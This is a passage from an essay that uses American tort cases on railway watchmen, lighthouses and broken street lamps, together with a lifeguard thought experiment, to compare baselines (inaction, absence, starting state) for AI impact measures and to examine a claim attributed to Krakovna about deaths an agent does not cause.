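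Failing to agree isn't quite inaction, because the lifeguard might still rescue her for nothing after the talks break down. But both baselines overlook what she has already done because of him, since both people are present in the imagined world and her earlier actions are unchanged. The choice between Gauthier and Viminitz also depends on the question being asked. Someone deciding whether to accept an offer needs to know what happens if she refuses, while someone judging whether the offer was fair has reason to ask how she came to need it.

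### The watchman in his shanty

American tort law, which covers when people must pay for harm they have caused, ordinarily does not require people to protect strangers. For example, a passer-by usually has no legal duty to rescue a drowning man. But someone who has started a protective service, even for free, may have to pay if it fails.

*Erie R. Co. v. Stewart* (1930), decided by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned a busy railway crossing in Cleveland. No law required a watchman there, but the railway had long employed one. Stewart was a passenger in a truck that a colleague was driving. He knew about the watchman and took the lack of a warning to mean that it was safe to cross. The watchman was in his shanty or just outside it and gave no warning until it was too late to prevent a train from hitting the truck.

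The judges upheld the jury's award to Stewart. They reasoned that once a railway has taught travellers to rely on a watchman, it must take reasonable care to keep that reliance from becoming "a trap". The railway could stop employing the watchman, but only after taking reasonable care to warn people.

Seeing nobody at this crossing wrongly suggested to drivers that no train was coming. If the crossing had never had a watchman, they would have had to look along the track, so he probably made the crash more likely than it would have been without him. Measured against an inaction baseline, however, he made no difference, because he did nothing until the last moment.

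The majority thought the watchman's absence alone would probably not count as negligence towards travellers who had never heard of him, though a jury could still decide that the crossing was dangerous enough to need a watchman. This fits an absence baseline, since such a traveller would have crossed in the same way if the railway had never employed one. Judge Tuttle agreed that Stewart should win but rejected this limit. He thought the railway owed everybody the same warning, because it can't tell which travellers know its customs and somebody might learn of the watchman a moment before reaching the track.

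Tuttle's reasoning would give the lifeguard the same duty to both swimmers, since he can't tell from his chair which of them is counting on him. That makes sense as a rule for how lifeguards should behave, but it doesn't change the fact that the bold swimmer would have drowned without him.

### A lighthouse that went out

In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a lighthouse, with four justices dissenting. The tug Navajo ran aground at night on Chandeleur Island, in the Gulf of Mexico, while the light there was out. Seawater got into the barge it was towing and did $62,659.70 of damage to a cargo of fertiliser. The owners blamed the Coast Guard for failing to check the light properly.

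The majority held that the Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse. But once it chose to run one and sailors came to rely on the light, it had to take due care to keep the light working, to find out if it went out, and then to repair it or warn people. Most of the argument was about whether the law allowed anyone to sue the government over this kind of work. The justices hadn't heard evidence about the accident, so they sent the case back for trial.

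The owners lost *Indian Towing Company v. United States* (1959) in the Eastern District of Louisiana. The trial judge found that the Coast Guard had inspected the light about three weeks before the accident. A switch that normally lasted between 20 and 60 years had then failed. He blamed the tug's master, who had gone more than two and a half hours without determining his position. The depth sounder was broken, there were no tide tables on board, and the mate had refused to take over because the master didn't know where they were.

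The judge also faulted the master for his "absolute reliance" on the light. Since 1949, official lists had described the light as unwatched, and the 1951 list warned that such lights might go out. Even without that warning, the master should have suspected a problem by midnight, when he should have seen either the light or a particular buoy but had seen neither. He kept going at the same speed for another twenty minutes.

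The trial shows how legal liability can differ from measured impact. Without the lighthouse, even this master might have stopped to measure the depth. If so, the lighthouse helped cause the wreck, and a comparison with its absence would count the damage as part of its impact, however foolish he was to trust it. The Coast Guard still didn't have to pay, because it had taken due care and warned sailors not to depend on the light.

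### The street lamp that nobody repaired

Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of the common law of torts, applies to anyone who undertakes, for money or for free, to provide a service that he should recognise as necessary for another's protection. If he fails to take reasonable care, he is liable for the resulting physical harm, provided that either his failure increased the risk of that harm or the harm came about because the other person relied on the service.

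The section doesn't specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. Another federal appeals decision, the Third Circuit's *Roger Turbe, Appellant, v. Government of the Virgin Islands* (1991), supplied one. A man with a machete attacked Roger Turbe near his home late one evening in July 1986. The street lights there had been out for some time, despite complaints from residents, and Turbe sued the local water and power authority. He argued that with working lights he would have seen the man and avoided him. The judges had to accept his account as true at that stage, but they still ruled against him.

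Turbe compared the street with broken lamps to the same street with working ones, while the judges compared it to the street as it would have been if the authority had never provided lamps. They reasoned that a badly run service always leaves people less safe than a well-run one, so under Turbe's reading anyone who stopped a protective service without notice could be liable. Under the judges' reading, the authority hadn't increased the risk, because the street was no darker than it would have been without its lamps.

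It may seem that nobody could ever win under such a rule, since a service that has stopped working looks just like no service. Some invented figures show why this is wrong:

| The street | Attacks per 100,000 walks home |
| --- | --- |
| Working lamps | 1 |
| No lamps, ever | 3 |
| Broken lamps, and residents take the same precautions as on a street without lamps | 3 |
| Broken lamps, and residents have given up those precautions | 5 |

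Turbe's comparison gives 3 − 1 = 2 extra attacks, while the judges' gives 3 − 3 = 0. But if residents have stopped carrying torches and sharing taxis because they expect the street to be lit, the judges' comparison gives 5 − 3 = 2. A court can therefore find that a failed service did harm even when it compares that service with one nobody ever began, because people without the service would have protected themselves. The Third Circuit said in a footnote that harm from reasonable reliance is a particular way of leaving somebody worse off.

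Turbe hadn't claimed that he changed his behaviour because of the lamps. The judges also required that the authority could have foreseen such a change, and they saw no sign that it could. That seems a little ungenerous, since people do choose lit streets over dark ones. But these lamps had been out for some time and the neighbours had been complaining, so it would have been hard to argue that anyone there still expected them to work.

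Under this comparison, an authority can also harm people in ways that don't involve reliance. The judges gave the examples of a defective lamp post that falls on a pedestrian and a badly placed lamp that might blind a driver. Neither accident could happen on a street without lamps. An inaction baseline might not count the lamp post's fall as harm by the authority, because the post falls while the authority is doing nothing.

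The judges drew support from a 1928 New York case in which a warehouse burned down because a water company had let the pressure in the hydrants drop. Benjamin Cardozo ruled for the company, reasoning that it had only withheld a benefit, unlike a surgeon who operates without sterilising his instruments. Without the surgeon, the patient would have had no wound. It is less clear that the warehouse would have burned without the water company, because the city would presumably have got water for its hydrants from somewhere else. The Third Circuit noted that Cardozo's court hadn't discussed reliance.

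The older Restatement used a slightly different baseline, the starting state. Somebody who helped for free could generally stop, provided he didn't leave the other person worse off than "when the services were begun". This baseline gives a different answer when the person's condition was already getting worse. If a neighbour drives a sick man halfway to hospital and then gives up, the man may be sicker than when they set out, but no sicker than if he had stayed at home without help.

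A comment on section 323 goes further, with the example of a rescuer who throws a rope to a drowning man, pulls him halfway to shore, and then abandons him without good reason. Nobody else could have helped, so the man is no worse off than if the rescuer had never come. According to the comment, a court might still find the rescuer liable, though there is no clear authority for this. Such a ruling would need a different baseline, probably what would have happened if the rescuer had carried on. An inaction baseline doesn't settle the case, because it is unclear whether somebody holding a rope does nothing by keeping hold of it or by letting go. The Third Circuit declined to extend the principle that far in a case about a street lamp.

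The duty to warn in the railway and lighthouse cases also covers less harm than a comparison with what would have happened if the service had never begun, because a warning corrects mistaken beliefs but doesn't restore lost capacity. If a fishing village let its own harbour light fall into ruin when the Coast Guard built a better one, closing the better light would leave the village worse off than if the Coast Guard had never come, even with a month's notice.

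### Deaths that would have happened anyway

A reader felt that killing somebody by doing nothing differs from failing to prevent a death, and asked Krakovna whether impact measures recognise the difference. She replied that they don't. She suggested that the feeling comes partly from the word "killing", which implies responsibility, and that one could equally say somebody died while you were doing nothing. In the same answer, she compared doing nothing to never being deployed. By that analogy, an agent is not responsible for a death that happens without it.

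This is right about the lifeguard's impact on the bold swimmer, who would have drowned even if he had been absent. It is wrong about the cautious swimmer because it treats doing nothing as equivalent to never having been deployed. She died while the lifeguard was doing nothing, but she would have lived if he had never been there. This is true whether we say that he "killed" her or that she "died".

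The inference fails whenever someone relied on the agent and would otherwise have acted in a way that prevented the death. That person need not be the victim. The bold swimmer wasn't relying on anyone, but a friend with a boat may have stayed at home because the beach had a lifeguard. Again, the imagined absence has to begin before the reliance does.

A defender could reply that Krakovna's conclusion was about an agent that nobody ever deployed, and that it is still true of such an agent. The cautious swimmer survives if nobody deploys the agent, so the claim never excluded her death. This is a good reply, but a designer who accepts it can no longer find out which deaths to exclude by simulating an agent that takes no-ops.

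The defender could also blame the reliance on whoever deployed the agent, since an agent has no say in its own deployment. The council put the lifeguard in the chair, so it would be reasonable to hold the council responsible for the presence effect and the lifeguard only for the activity effect. The Sixth Circuit did not need to divide responsibility this way, because the railway had both started the custom and employed the watchman. But the division gets harder to defend once the agent has been at work for a while. If the lifeguard had spent the morning pulling people out of the water, his own conduct would have helped persuade the cautious swimmer that it was safe to go out.

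If the council had put up a sign saying that nobody was on duty, the defender could say that the woman had no good reason to rely on the lifeguard, as the trial judge said of the tug's master. That may well excuse the lifeguard. But if she ignored the sign and went out because she saw him in the chair, her death is still part of the difference between his presence and his absence.

People can also be responsible for harm that is not part of their impact. The law sometimes requires people to protect others because of the relationship between them, whatever would have happened otherwise. The Third Circuit cited an earlier ruling against a transport authority over an assault on a badly lit subway platform. The authority had a duty because it had opened the platform to the public. A lifeguard's duty comes from his job. The bold swimmer's death is not part of the lifeguard's impact by either baseline,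 but the council would still be right to dismiss him.
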